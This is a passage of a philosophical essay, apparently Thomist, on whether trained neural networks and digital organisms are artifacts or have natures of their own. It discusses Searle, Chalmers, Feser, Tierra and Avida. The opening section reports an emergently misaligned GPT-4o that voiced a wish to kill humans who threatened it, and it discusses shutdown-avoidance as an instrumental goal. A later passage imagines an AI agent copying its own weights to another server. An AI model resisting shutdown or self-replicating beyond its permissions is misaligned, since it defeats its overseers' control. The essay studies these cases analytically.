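Emergent misalignment appears mostly in the text a model produces, so an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) is a better example of a learned goal. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles, so it had not lost its skill, but it was not pursuing the goal its makers intended.

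A Thomist can say that the makers imposed this goal without intending it. A heat-seeking missile that chases a flare does so because of how its makers built it, though they hoped it would do something else, and nobody thinks that reaching flares is the missile's own end. Similarly, the makers of the game-playing program chose levels in which running to the end was always rewarded.

This reply has a problem. If an end "comes from a maker" whenever the maker caused it, then a sheepdog's urge to herd comes from its breeders, yet the urge is the dog's own. And if Gaine is right that things with natures can be made, we cannot conclude that an end is not a thing's own just because a maker caused it. A Thomist therefore needs the other half of Aristotle's idea, that a thing's end is its good. Herding and running are part of a dog's life, and a dog that never gets to do them may be worse off. The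 program is not obviously worse off if someone stops it halfway through a level.

When researchers asked the misaligned GPT-4o for its wish, it said that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it, so that it could be safe and function freely. Vetter and colleagues traced the underlying patterns to stories about villains, so the wish probably reflects those villains more than any good of the model's own, such as a life to protect. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, the organization behind the experiment, says such models are "not coherent", because the same model gives a kind answer one moment and a malicious one the next. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. If Li and colleagues are right, the malice fades as the questions get further from the fine-tuning data, whereas a vine seeks the light even in soil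 unlike that of its nursery.

These malicious tendencies therefore seem not to be ends at all, whether imposed or the network's own. Aristotle allows for features that serve no end even in living things. In the *Generation of Animals* he says that an eye is for the sake of something, but that its being blue is not. The colour results from the matter and from how the eye developed.

Self-preservation is the instrumental goal that most resembles an end of a living thing, but on Fourie's account it is only a means. A system that avoids shutdown to finish a task preserves itself for the sake of the task, whereas a vine's roots and leaves work for the sake of the vine. If a network gave up its tasks to keep itself in good condition, and did so in situations quite unlike its training, that would be evidence that it had an end of its own.

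## Searle's wall and whether computation needs an observer

The Thomist reply that training is still an art assumes that a network has a definite form, whether or not anyone reads its numbers as a computation. The American philosopher John Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that nothing computes because of its physics alone. If he was right, there seems to be a very short proof that every AI system is an artifact, no matter how its weights came about. (This argument is separate from his better-known Chinese Room, which is about whether running a program is enough for understanding.)

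### The wall and the gate

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computer as a device that follows a program to change 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s and to move along a tape. In a laptop, people treat voltages as 0s and 1s, but many other things could serve the same purpose. Searle quotes writers who propose cogs, water pipes, trained pigeons, and cats that pull gates open. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, but a computer, on this definition, only needs states that somebody can label.

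Searle infers that nearly everything is a computer. "The wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program," he says, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as that word processor. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program.

Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. Preston, commenting on Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, notes that Searle thought a different argument was more fundamental. It holds that a physical state counts as a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one. Searle compares computers to chairs. People might discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but none would function as a chair until somebody used or regarded it as one. Similarly, a scientist might find a pattern of events in a brain that matches a text editor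 step for step, but this alone would not mean that the brain was running a text editor. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle was a little more guarded and said only that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the idea of something being a computer intrinsically.

A single logic gate shows the point better than the wall does. Searle mentions the philosopher Ned Block's remark that a voltage stands for 1 only "conventionally". Suppose a gate works with 4 volts and 7 volts, and outputs 7 volts only when both inputs are 7 volts.

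| Inputs | Output | With 7 volts as 1 | With 7 volts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If 7 volts counts as 1, the gate is an AND gate, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 7 volts counts as 0, it is an OR gate, because it outputs 1 when either input is 1. The gate is physically the same in both cases, and no measurement of it would show which reading is correct.

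The choice also affects larger circuits. One example is a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers and starts again from 0 after 255. If 7 volts means 1, the circuit adds correctly, but if 7 volts means 0, it gives one more than the sum. For example, the voltages that mean 2 and 3 when 7 volts means 0 mean 253 and 252 when 7 volts means 1. The circuit adds 253 and 252 to get 505, which becomes 249 because the count starts again from 0 after 255. The voltages for 249 mean 6 when 7 volts means 0.

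### An argument that all AI is artifact

Searle was writing about brains, but it is easy to extend his argument to trained networks:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules.
2. A physical state is a symbol only because someone treats it as one.
3. So a machine computes only because someone treats its states as symbols.
4. Training changes a machine's physical states and nothing else.
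5. So training cannot make a machine compute in its own right.
6. An AI system is an AI system because of what it computes.
7. Whatever is the kind of thing it is only because of how people use or treat it is an artifact.
8. So every AI system is an artifact, however its weights came about.

This would suit a Thomist because it makes the debate about "grown" and "built" irrelevant. In *Welcome to the machine* (2014), Feser says that whether people made a thing is secondary. New breeds of dog, water synthesized in a laboratory and probably plastic have substantial forms, while a pile of stones that rolled down a hill does not. The argument from Searle does not depend on who made a network, or on whether anyone did.

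However, the argument shows at most that a network is an artifact insofar as it is a computer. Searle accepted that the argument applies equally to the brain. He held that the brain is not intrinsically a computer, but that its neurobiological processes are as real as digestion. So a thing can be a computer only relative to its users and still have a nature under some other description. A commenter on Feser's 2023 post holds that anyone who throws a rock at a rabbit imposes an end on the rock and so makes it an artifact. If so, the rock is an artifact as a missile but still a natural thing as a rock.

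Refuting Searle's argument would do little to show that a trained network is not an artifact. A carburettor mixes fuel with air whatever anybody thinks about it, and it is still an artifact. The same could be true of a network, even if computing turned out to be just as physical a process.

The argument matters more for the question of form, because if a trained machine were only silicon and charge until somebody interpreted it, there would be no trained form to call accidental or substantial.

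### What it takes to run a program

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers answered Hilary Putnam's more detailed version of the wall argument. Putnam considered a rock over seven minutes. Radiation from outside keeps altering the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. Putnam called its states during the odd minutes A and its states during the even minutes B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as a simple two-state machine would.

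Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go through this sequence. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock would have gone into some state that Putnam had not labelled. A system runs a program only if each state would lead to the right next state, including states that do not come up on a particular run.

He then finds that this requirement is still too weak for machines that take no input, because any object that contains a clock (a part that reliably goes through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) would run all of them. So he also requires that the system respond to inputs, and that its state consist of many parts that can vary independently and affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects meet these conditions for a complicated program. He had already concluded in *On implementing a computation* (1994)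 that Searle's criticism fails, because a system runs a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

Jack Copeland, in *What Is Computation?* (1996), objects to how the wall's states are labeled. Someone who wants to match the molecules to WordStar needs a record of what WordStar does, and can then label each state of the wall to fit. Because the labels are added only afterward, they don't help predict what the wall would do if a user typed another letter.

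A trained network passes these tests easily. Researchers can change one number inside it, and the other numbers change as expected from the network's design. Nanda and colleagues tested cases that do not normally arise by removing single frequencies from their addition network's scores. The requirement about separate parts also distinguishes a Clock network from a Pizza network that gives the same answers, which a test of inputs and outputs alone could not do. However, Chalmers stipulates that each part of the state has its own physical region, and a chip uses the same circuits for one layer after another, so a network's units have no fixed places in the hardware. He says there are other ways to divide a system into parts, and applying his account to networks on ordinary chips probably requires one of them.

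But the gate passes the tests too, on both readings. Whatever the inputs, it would give the right output for AND, and with the labels reversed it would give the right output for OR. Chalmers can accept that it implements both. Similarly, a tin can looks round from above and rectangular from the side, and it has both outlines wherever the viewer stands. This seems to be the right answer to Searle. It means a machine implements a small family of related computations, rather than every computation, as the wall does in Searle's argument.

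Not everyone accepts the causal conditions. Paul Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, argues that any mapping from physical to formal states is enough, and concludes that implementing a program is "a purely observer-dependent act of ascription". Mark Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done. The debate is usually about whether the right program would be enough for a mind, and there Bishop's doubt has some force. Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's worry that cutting an idle connection could hardly end a system's experience. An Aristotelian has less reason to distrust claims about what a thing would do, since having a power means that a thing would act in a certain way under the right conditions, just as a vine in a dark shed would climb toward light if there were any.

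Gualtiero Piccinini leaves meaning out of the definition of computation. On his mechanistic account, as Jordan Wales (2022) summarises it in *Metaphysics, Meaning, and Morality*, computing is manipulating a machine's states according to a rule stated only in terms of the mechanism. For the gate, the rule is that 7 volts come out only when 7 volts go in on both sides, and "AND" and "OR" are labels that people add. Piccinini grants that shared human purposes must still fix the level at which the mechanism is described. For example, someone has to decide that 6.9 and 7.1 volts count as the same and that the warmth of the casing does not count. Schweizer replies that the account is therefore observer-dependent, although not arbitrary, and Wales agrees.

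People's purposes fix only some of a trained network's levels of description. Engineers decided which voltages count as the same number, but nobody decided that the addition network would use five frequencies. Researchers had to discover that its behaviour made sense at that level.

### Adding or multiplying

The trick with the gate also works on the addition network, whose inputs are 113 items that people call 0 to 112. Suppose someone renames each item *n* as the remainder when 4 to the power *n* is divided by 227. Items 2, 3 and 5 become 16, 64 and 116. The network used to output 5 for inputs 2 and 3, so it now outputs 116 for 16 and 64. This is correct as multiplication modulo 227, since 16 × 64 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 116 when divided by 227. The same holds for every other pair, so the network that added modulo 113 now multiplies modulo 227, without any change to its weights.

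The circles and rotations are the same under both sets of names. So Searle seems to be right that whether the network is "adding" depends on the people who name the inputs, but wrong if he means that nothing in the network is independent of them.

*Computational Implementation* (2016) describes computational models as abstract entities that have no location and take no part in causal interactions. A form in Aristotle's sense has to be in the thing, so a network's form cannot strictly be the abstract algorithm, but it can be the causal arrangement that the algorithm describes.

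### Feser's way out

In *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (2016), Feser argues that Searle's objection "has not been, and cannot be, successfully rebutted by his naturalist critics". He also thinks that computational descriptions pick out what Daniel Dennett called "real patterns" in nature, meaning regularities that make a system much easier to predict. On this view, biologists who speak of the genome as a program are getting something right.

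His solution is that computational notions are Aristotle's formal and final causes under new names. An algorithm, like a form, is a pattern that different materials can have. It also has to have an outcome, as a process with a final cause does. If nature contains forms and ends, a natural process can have something like a program without a user assigning it one. Feser says in a blog post, *Science, computers, and Aristotle* (2017), that anyone who thinks the brain or the genome is a kind of computer is really an Aristotelian.

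Oddly, this means that a genome could have a program in its own right but a laptop could not, because Feser counts computers as artifacts. Whether a trained network is more like the genome or the laptop depends on whether its form and ends are its own. Its patterns are real, as the experiments on the addition network show, but so are the patterns in a hammock, whose knots let us predict well where it will sag. Feser's account therefore cannot show that a network has an intrinsic computational order unless we already have another reason to think it has a nature.

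Feser also argues that physics does not fix what a machine computes, using a function that Saul Kripke invented and called "quus". The value of *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise (Feser 2017). So 52 quus 3 is 55, and 68 quus 100 is 5. In *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), Feser claims that no physical feature of a computer can determine whether it is carrying out addition or "quaddition", no matter how far its outputs extend.

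The website Stablecross says in *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle*... that this is false. It argues that the programming is in the wiring, and that because adding and quadding are different methods, an engineer who traced the wires could tell them apart. The addition network supports this. It has few enough inputs that anyone can test every pair, and Nanda and colleagues also traced its method. But nobody can tell from the wiring alone which answers are mistakes. The Pizza network that researchers cut down to one circle usually gave something other than the sum. It can be described as adding badly or as computing a less familiar function perfectly, and people prefer the first description because they wanted sums. Feser is right that this standard of correctness comes from people, but his example is not enough to show that the machine's actual behaviour is indeterminate.

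Stablecross accepts that the status of a symbol is observer-relative and denies that this is a problem, since observers are part of nature. But the people who sit on chairs are also part of nature, and that doesn't make chairs natural kinds. Stablecross also argues that all logic gates are goal-oriented, because they turn several inputs into one output, and that anything people build from gates is therefore goal-oriented too. Thomists might agree with more of this than the writer expects, since Aquinas held that everything that acts, even without a mind, acts for an end. They would add that a gate's tendency belongs to its silicon, as the tendency to fall belongs to the iron in a knife.

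### States that training kept for their effects

Training may be a better source of ends than the gates. The molecules in Searle's wall would move the same way even if nobody had ever written WordStar, but the charges in a trained network are where they are because of their effect on the loss.

Many philosophers of biology explain functions in a similar way. They say hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts that pumped kept animals alive long enough to have offspring. By the same reasoning, the five frequencies were for getting the answers right before any researcher looked at them, because training changed the weights according to their effects whether or not anyone was watching.

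This is probably the strongest reason to think that parts of a network have functions without anyone interpreting them. It does not follow that the functions serve the network. The evolved antenna also has its bends because of their effects, and the bends serve the engineers. Likewise, people chose the loss that the network was trained to reduce. An animal dies if its heart stops pumping. If the addition network loses a frequency, its loss goes up, which is bad only for someone who wanted correct sums.

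Training also does not settle whether the chip is adding or multiplying, because the optimizer responds to voltages, not to the names people give them. Searle's claim that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the machine that runs it is a further obstacle. If he is right, a trained arrangement directs the chip's powers and adds none of its own, which is what Thomists expect of an accidental form.

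### Wales and the seeds in things

Wales starts from a view close to Searle's. He quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who writes that "a computer does not even really compute" and that people compute, using it as a tool. Wales accepts that people give a computer its meaning, as they do with printed text. But he doubts that we are the ones computing when a system matches fingerprints by formulas that its own designers cannot follow. He asks how something whose meaning is merely assigned can fit the world so well. Part of his answer is that artifacts are contingent but "not arbitrary".

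He imagines a network that people train to tell grasses, wildflowers and trees apart. An early layer might respond in the same way to the ridges on a blade of grass, the stalk of a valerian plant and the needles of some conifers. Botanists do not class these plants together, but they share this likeness because ridges stiffen narrow, mostly hollow structures. The network would have learned something true about plants that its trainers' categories did not include.

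Wales explains this with an idea from Augustine (354–430), who held that at the creation God planted *rationes seminales* in things, seed-like causal principles that unfold over time as things act on one another. Wales says training attunes a network to these principles, and he compares the network to a piano with the sustaining pedal held down, whose strings sound back the tones of a shout. The network also transforms what it receives, to bring out the relations that interest its trainers. Wales calls it an "artifactual memoria", after Augustine's word for memory, which Augustine understood as a way of seeing formed by a person's past judgements. For Wales, natural things refer ultimately to God, whereas the network refers to the people whose purposes it serves.

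Gaine makes a related suggestion in his reply to Feser. He says that the real patterns that computational notions track exist in a higher way in the Word of God, which Augustine called God's art, "full of the living patterns of all things". Together with Wales's account, this would explain how a network could contain a deep order without having a nature, since the order would come from the things recorded in the data.

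But a network is attuned to its data, which people collect. If every photograph of a conifer had snow in it, the network might learn to recognise snow. Wales acknowledges that networks can learn false correlations and shortcuts, and claims only that a network is attuned to nature "in some measure" when real causes connect its data. That is reasonable, though it means that whoever chose the photographs partly determines how well the network is attuned to nature.

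His account also fits the view that a network's order is both real and accidental. Wax pressed against a key takes the key's shape, and a locksmith can use the impression to cut a copy that opens the door. The fit between the shape and the lock does not depend on how anyone interprets it, but the shape is still only an accidental form of the wax.

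## Digital organisms, made or alive

The addition network can fail only by the standard of people who want correct sums, but some programs can fail by a standard that nobody chose. These programs copy themselves and compete for computer memory, and a copying error can end a program's line regardless of what anyone wanted from it. Some researchers in artificial life, the field that builds and studies lifelike systems, say that such programs are alive. If they are right, people can make living things by writing code, and it would be harder to argue that a trained network must be an artifact because it is a program.

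### Tierra and its parasites

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a virtual computer that ran as a program on a real one. He wrote a single self-copying program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000. It could do nothing except copy itself, in four steps:

- It found the markers at its own beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length.
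- It requested a free block of memory of that length.
- It copied its instructions into the block one at a time.
- It executed a "divide" instruction, which gave the copy a processor of its own, so that both programs could run.

Tierra's operating system gave each program short turns on the processor. When memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, mostly old ones and those that had made many errors. Variation came from random changes to memory and copying mistakes.

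Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A change to one instruction could turn the marker for the copying routine into a second end marker. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, which did not include the copying routine. The short copy could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run, though not overwrite, one another's code, so the short copy could use a longer neighbour's copying routine. Parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, then died off, and the hosts recovered, much as predators and prey do.

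Ray had planned none of this. Hosts of 79 instructions evolved with resistance to the 45-instruction parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame that resistance. Other programs captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves.

### Avida and the evolution of a hard task

Programs in Tierra had no assigned task. Avida, a later system, rewards programs for performing logic operations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how complex abilities evolve. Each population started as 3,600 copies of a hand-written 50-instruction program, in which 15 instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing.

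In Avida, a program that performed a logic operation on strings of 32 binary digits ran faster afterwards, and so copied itself sooner. The simplest operations doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU gives a 1 wherever two strings have the same digit, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 when both digits are 1 and 1 otherwise, and a program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU.

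Over about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, and none evolved it, although these populations tried more programs on average. EQU had to evolve from parts that were already useful for simpler operations. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which it needed for EQU. The mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU did not work without it.

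The researchers chose the rewards, so performing the logic function EQU looks like an imposed end, as achieving a low loss does for a neural network. Nobody had to reward copying, because programs that copied themselves badly left fewer copies. But a person wrote the power to copy into the ancestor program, as Ray did in Tierra, so a Thomist can trace that power back to a human maker.

### Replicators from random code

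In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without an ancestor program. They filled a memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters, in a language with ten instructions. In each round the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and the system gave no rewards. The researchers describe a self-copying program S meeting another program F as a chemical reaction, S + F → 2S, in which F is the food.

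In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds, and the share was roughly the same without random mutations. In a language with only one instruction, where the shortest self-copying program the researchers could write had 60 characters, none appeared even after billions of executions. None appeared in a variant of that language that allows a self-copying program of 25 characters either.

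The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, and not simply by chance. A follow-up by some of the same team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, gives chance a larger part. Using a new test for individual replicators, they had to check about 5 million programs to find one when running the system. They had to check 29 million when generating every character at random, but only about 450,000 when about half of the characters were instructions. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search in the language Lisp. Interaction between programs lets a replicator spread once one exists.

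Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with 524,288 random programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and gave each of 32 groups a polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of interacting with another from 0.3 to 1, but the system itself never copied programs. The first replicators used all 32 of their bytes for copying code. Later ones used one instruction that copies a whole block, which left room for arithmetic, and programs that could both copy themselves and calculate then spread.

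Nobody wrote these replicators, but people wrote the languages, including the copying instructions, and the rules for pairing programs. The question is whether the replicators are alive and, if so, whether their power to live came from the programmers or from the code.

### Models of life or living things

Strong artificial life is the claim that such programs are alive, not just models of living things. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, quotes Christopher Langton, a founder of the field, who hoped to build computer models "so lifelike that they would cease to be models of life". Langton argued that any list of criteria broad enough to cover all known living things would also cover certain computer processes. Ray likewise wrote that he meant "to synthesize rather than simulate life". He counted a system as living if it copies itself and can keep evolving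 without a fixed limit, and concluded from Tierra that creating life is rather easy.

Ray's definition fits populations better than individuals, since a single oak is alive but does not evolve. Langton's argument depends on a list that does not include taking in matter and building a body from it, which all known living things do. With that added, the list covers every organism on Earth and no program. Ray compares processor time to energy and memory to living space, but a program in Tierra does not turn either into more of itself the way a vine turns water and air into wood.

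In a 1989 paper, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished a simulation, which uses symbols to stand for a thing, from a realization, which physically does what the thing does. Making a simulation more accurate does not turn it into a realization. But Pattee did not rule out life in a computer. Olson quotes him asking why we should restrict life to environments that are not symbolic. In 1992, the philosopher Elliott Sober granted that life might occur in many materials but denied it follows that running a program is enough for life. For example, many kinds of body can digest food, but a program that models digestion does not digest food.

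Stevan Harnad, in *Artificial Life*, calls virtual organisms "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". The comparison works for feeding and breathing, but it is weaker for copying. A simulated furnace heats nothing, but a program in Tierra does leave a second copy of itself in the computer's memory, and the two patterns of charge match whether or not anyone reads them as instructions. So the programs literally have at least one ability of living things.

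### Which thing would be alive

Olson asks a question that he later asked about thinking machines, namely which object the claim is about. He considers four answers:

- The organism is a pattern of pure information, like a program as distinct from its copies. But such a pattern never changes, whereas living things grow and die. Calling it alive would be like calling the species of Indian elephants alive, over and above the elephants.
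- It is an electronic process. But an elephant's metabolism is also a process, and if that were alive as well as the elephant, there would be two living things wherever we see one.
- It lives in a separate world that the programmer creates. But then Tolkien created real hobbits when he wrote about them. A program specifies its world in far more detail than a novel does, but detail doesn't make a description true of anything.
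- It is a piece of the computer's hardware.

Olson finds the hardware answer the easiest to defend, though it is strange. The organism would be a spidery thing of metal and silicon, and could move only by coming to include more or less of the machine. It would die when the program stopped, "leaving behind a wiry corpse". He doesn't think this is obviously absurd. A special kind of chemical activity unites lifeless atoms into a bacterium, so perhaps a special kind of electronic activity could unite bits of a circuit.

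Tierra makes the answer harder to accept, because all its programs take turns on the same physical processor. If a program's active part is that processor, then hundreds of organisms have the same active part. If the organism is only its block of memory, then it is a passive record that something else reads.

### Aquinas on self-motion

In *Question 18. The life of God*, from the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks what it is to live. He starts with animals, because they are clearly alive. We say that an animal begins to live when it begins to move of itself, and that it is dead when only something else can move it. He concludes that living things are those that move themselves, where "move" covers growth, sensation and thought as well as movement from place to place. He says that flowing water is called "living" only by likeness, since its motion comes from whatever produced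 the water.

He also ranks living things by how much of their movement comes from themselves. Plants carry out their own growth, but their nature fixes the form and end of that growth. Animals also acquire, through their senses, the forms that guide their movement. Human beings can use reason to set their own ends. A digital organism would only need to reach the level of a plant to count as alive, so the fact that Tierra's programs neither perceive nor think does not rule them out.

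Aquinas distinguishes actions that pass into something else, such as heating or cutting, from actions that remain in the agent, such as sensing and understanding. The first kind perfects the thing acted on, and the second perfects the agent. Later Thomists often count a plant's feeding and growth as the second kind too, because the plant turns its food into itself. When a program copies itself into another block of memory, the action looks more like heating, since it benefits the copy and leaves the original unchanged. A vine also makes seeds, but on this Thomist view its growth is an action that remains in the agent.

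According to Aquinas, self-motion is only the sign from which life takes its name. To live is to exist in a certain kind of nature, so "living" describes a thing essentially, not accidentally. This is a problem for the hardware answer. If loading a program made part of a chip alive, the chip could not simply acquire life as a man acquires a tan. That part would have to stop being silicon and metal in the ordinary sense, become a new substance, and turn back when someone switched off the power, and the chip shows no sign of this.

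### Animals without parents

Having no living parent does not count against the replicators. Aquinas thought that when animals come from rotting matter, the influence of the heavenly bodies does what the power in the seed does in ordinary reproduction. He rejected Avicenna's view that any animal could arise from the right mixture of elements. *Thomas Aquinas on the Proportionate Causes of Living Species* (Carl 2020) explains that Aquinas required a parent of the same species for what he called perfect animals.

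Aquinas allowed in the *Summa* that new species might appear by putrefaction, but held that they would have existed beforehand in the active powers that the stars and elements received at the beginning. A defender of digital life could similarly argue that the copying instructions are powers the programmers gave the system at the start, and that replicators arise from them without anyone designing one.

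Modern Thomists no longer expect animals to come from mud, but they still hold that something in the causes has to be adequate to the effect. Chance can put 64 characters in the right order, and the copying instruction can then copy them. But the defender still needs a cause that could make the result a single living thing, and a rule for pairing strings does not seem to be one.

### Maintenance, boundaries and reproduction

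The programs do best on reproduction, and worse on the other things that organisms do.

| | Does it maintain itself? | What keeps it distinct from its surroundings? | How does it reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liana vine | Yes, it feeds and heals | Tissue that it grows | By its own seeds and shoots |
| Program in Tierra | No | The operating system's rules | Its own or a neighbour's instructions copy it |
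| Replicator from random code | No | The rule for splitting pairs | Its own instructions copy it |
| Trained network | No | A file that people define | People copy the file |

A program in Tierra does not repair itself. A changed instruction stays changed, and Ray remarks that background mutations prevent any program from living forever. Cicala and colleagues found that the compact replicators kept working after mutations more often than the early ones did, but a thing can withstand damage without repairing it, as a granite block does. Replicators sometimes write a good copy over a damaged neighbour, which preserves the type. A defender might say that the whole population is the living thing, but it would then have no more unity than a colony of separate plants.

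Ray called the rule that protects each program's memory a "semi-permeable membrane". A living cell builds and repairs its own membrane, but Tierra's operating system enforces this one from outside. The programs that arose from random code have even less of a boundary, because the system cuts every joined pair at the same point, whatever the code has done. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran a version with one long tape and no separate programs. Replicators still appeared, as stretches of the tape with no fixed edges.

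Physical machines might have a stronger claim to being alive than digital organisms. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* describes an imaginary colony of self-copying robots that travels to the asteroid belt, gathers materials, builds new colonies and over decades evolves beyond its programmers' expectations. The essay compares it to an ant colony, since both can thrive or fail to thrive. These robots would take in matter and use it, which no program in Tierra does. But a robot assembled by other robots is a product of their work, like a car from an automated factory, whereas an ant grows from an egg. A Thomist would want to know whether any single robot grows or heals, and whether its parts depend on the whole robot to be what they are.

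A trained network is further from reproducing itself than Tierra's programs are, because it normally takes no part in making its own copies. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do mention networks that other researchers trained to output their own weights while doing another task. Such a network produces a list of numbers, which is only a description of a network until another program loads it. An AI agent with access to a server could go further by copying its weights file to a second machine and starting it there. It would then reproduce about as literally as the ancestor did in Tierra, but it would still lack the other two abilities.

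### Evolution and gradient descent

Ray distinguishes Tierra from most computer evolution by what does the copying, which determines what counts as success. In most models, a central program copies the candidates according to criteria that people write, as in the search that found NASA's antenna. Tierra's programs copy themselves, so what succeeds depends on them and their neighbours, and changes as the programs evolve. Lacking a copying routine would have been fatal to the ancestor when it was alone in the memory, but it became an advantage once the memory was full of hosts.

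Gradient descent resembles the antenna search because people choose its standard of success, the loss. Avida is somewhere between gradient descent and Tierra, because its programs copy themselves but the researchers decide which logic operations bring extra speed. So evolution in Tierra is closer to nature than gradient descent is, at least in where its standard of success comes from.

Selection among Tierra's programs doesn't show that they have natures. Thomists who accept biological evolution can say that selection acts on living things that already have natures and helps determine which kinds survive. On this view, selection among programs would sort arrangements of memory without giving them natures. Someone who thinks the programs do have natures can answer that life on Earth presumably began when nonliving chemistry produced something living, and ask why a computer's memory couldn't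 do the same. Thomists can again appeal to natural potency. Molecules can become part of a living cell, but a memory cell stays what it was, whether it holds part of a replicator or a network's weights. I find this persuasive for existing systems, though it would be less so for a machine that built its own parts.

Ray also cites the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which evolve their own criteria of success would be of little use to us, since those criteria might well diverge from ours. Developers who want a useful network therefore have a good reason to choose the loss themselves.

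## Language models as stores of meaning or knowers

A language model has a weaker claim than Ray's programs to being alive in the way a vine is. But it answers questions, writes programs and proves theorems, and Aquinas ranked understanding above growth. He also thought that angels understand without bodies, so a model's failure to grow does not settle whether it knows anything.

Whether a language model knows things or only stores meaning matters for whether a trained network is an artifact. A cookery book knows nothing about sauces and contains only what a cook wrote down. If a language model is a very large and flexible book, its content comes from writers, much as an artifact's end comes from its maker. If a model knows what it writes about, it has an operation that Thomists ascribe only to things with a nature, such as animals and human beings. Thomists often argue in the other direction,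 that a network knows nothing because it is an artifact. That may be sound, but they can't then use the network's ignorance as evidence that it is an artifact.

### How Aquinas explains knowing

In *De Anima*, Aristotle says that a sense takes in the form of a thing without its matter, as wax takes the shape of a signet ring without the gold. Aquinas builds on this in Question 14 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, where he says that a thing that cannot know has only its own form, while a knower can also have the forms of other things. A botanist who understands oaks, for example, has the form of an oak without becoming one. Aquinas concludes that a thing can know to the extent that it is free from matter. Plants are wholly material and know nothing, the senses receive forms without matter, and the intellect is even freer from matter than the senses.

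The wax does not perceive the ring, so taking on a shape cannot be enough for perception. Aquinas observes in Question 78 that heated water becomes hot, but the pupil of an eye that sees red does not become red. He calls the eye's kind of change "spiritual", and says that if ordinary change were enough, every physical object would feel whenever something altered it. A digital camera complicates this distinction, because the file that records a red apple is not red either. A Thomist can answer that the camera has received only a pattern of charge, which people read as red.

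Human understanding, as Aquinas describes it in Questions 84 and 85, starts from the senses and goes through several steps:

- Someone sees a horse, and the imagination keeps an image of it with its particular colour, size and place.
- A power that Aquinas calls the agent intellect draws out of such images what belongs to being a horse and leaves out what belongs only to this horse. This is abstraction.
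- The mind keeps the result, a universal concept that applies to every horse.
- To use the concept, the person turns back to images. Aquinas gives this as the reason why people reach for examples, and why damage to the brain can stop them thinking about things they already know.

Ayala (2018), in a doctoral thesis on these parts of the *Summa*, argues that the agent intellect gives a universal its abstract way of existing but not its content, because the nature is already present in the things themselves. Human concepts therefore get their content from outside, so it is no objection to a language model that its content comes from outside too. The objection has to be that the model gets its content only from other people's words, or that it does nothing comparable to abstraction.

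Aquinas also argues that no bodily organ could do what the intellect does. Matter receives everything as something particular. For example, a horse pressed into wax has one size and one posture. He says in Question 75 that if people understood with an organ, they would know only individuals, but they also know what a horse is in general. He concludes that the intellect must be immaterial. The intellect's immateriality is the most disputed premise in the Thomist case, and only some objections to knowing machines depend on it.

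### Signs and books

Aquinas explains in *Question Eleven* how words can give knowledge that they do not contain. An objector argues that a pupil who does not know what a stone is cannot know what the word "stone" means, and a pupil who does know has nothing to learn from it. Aquinas answers that the pupil already knows the thing in part. Someone learning what a human being is must already know what an animal is, or a substance, or at least a being. The words direct the pupil's attention to principles, and the knowledge comes from those principles, not from the words.

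Aquinas says that a teacher's words, heard or read, cause knowledge just as things outside the mind do, because the learner's agent intellect draws the forms from both. He considers the words closer to knowledge than the things, since they are signs of what somebody has already understood. In the third part of the *Summa*, he says that a spoken word can rouse another person's mind because it comes from a concept in the speaker's mind.

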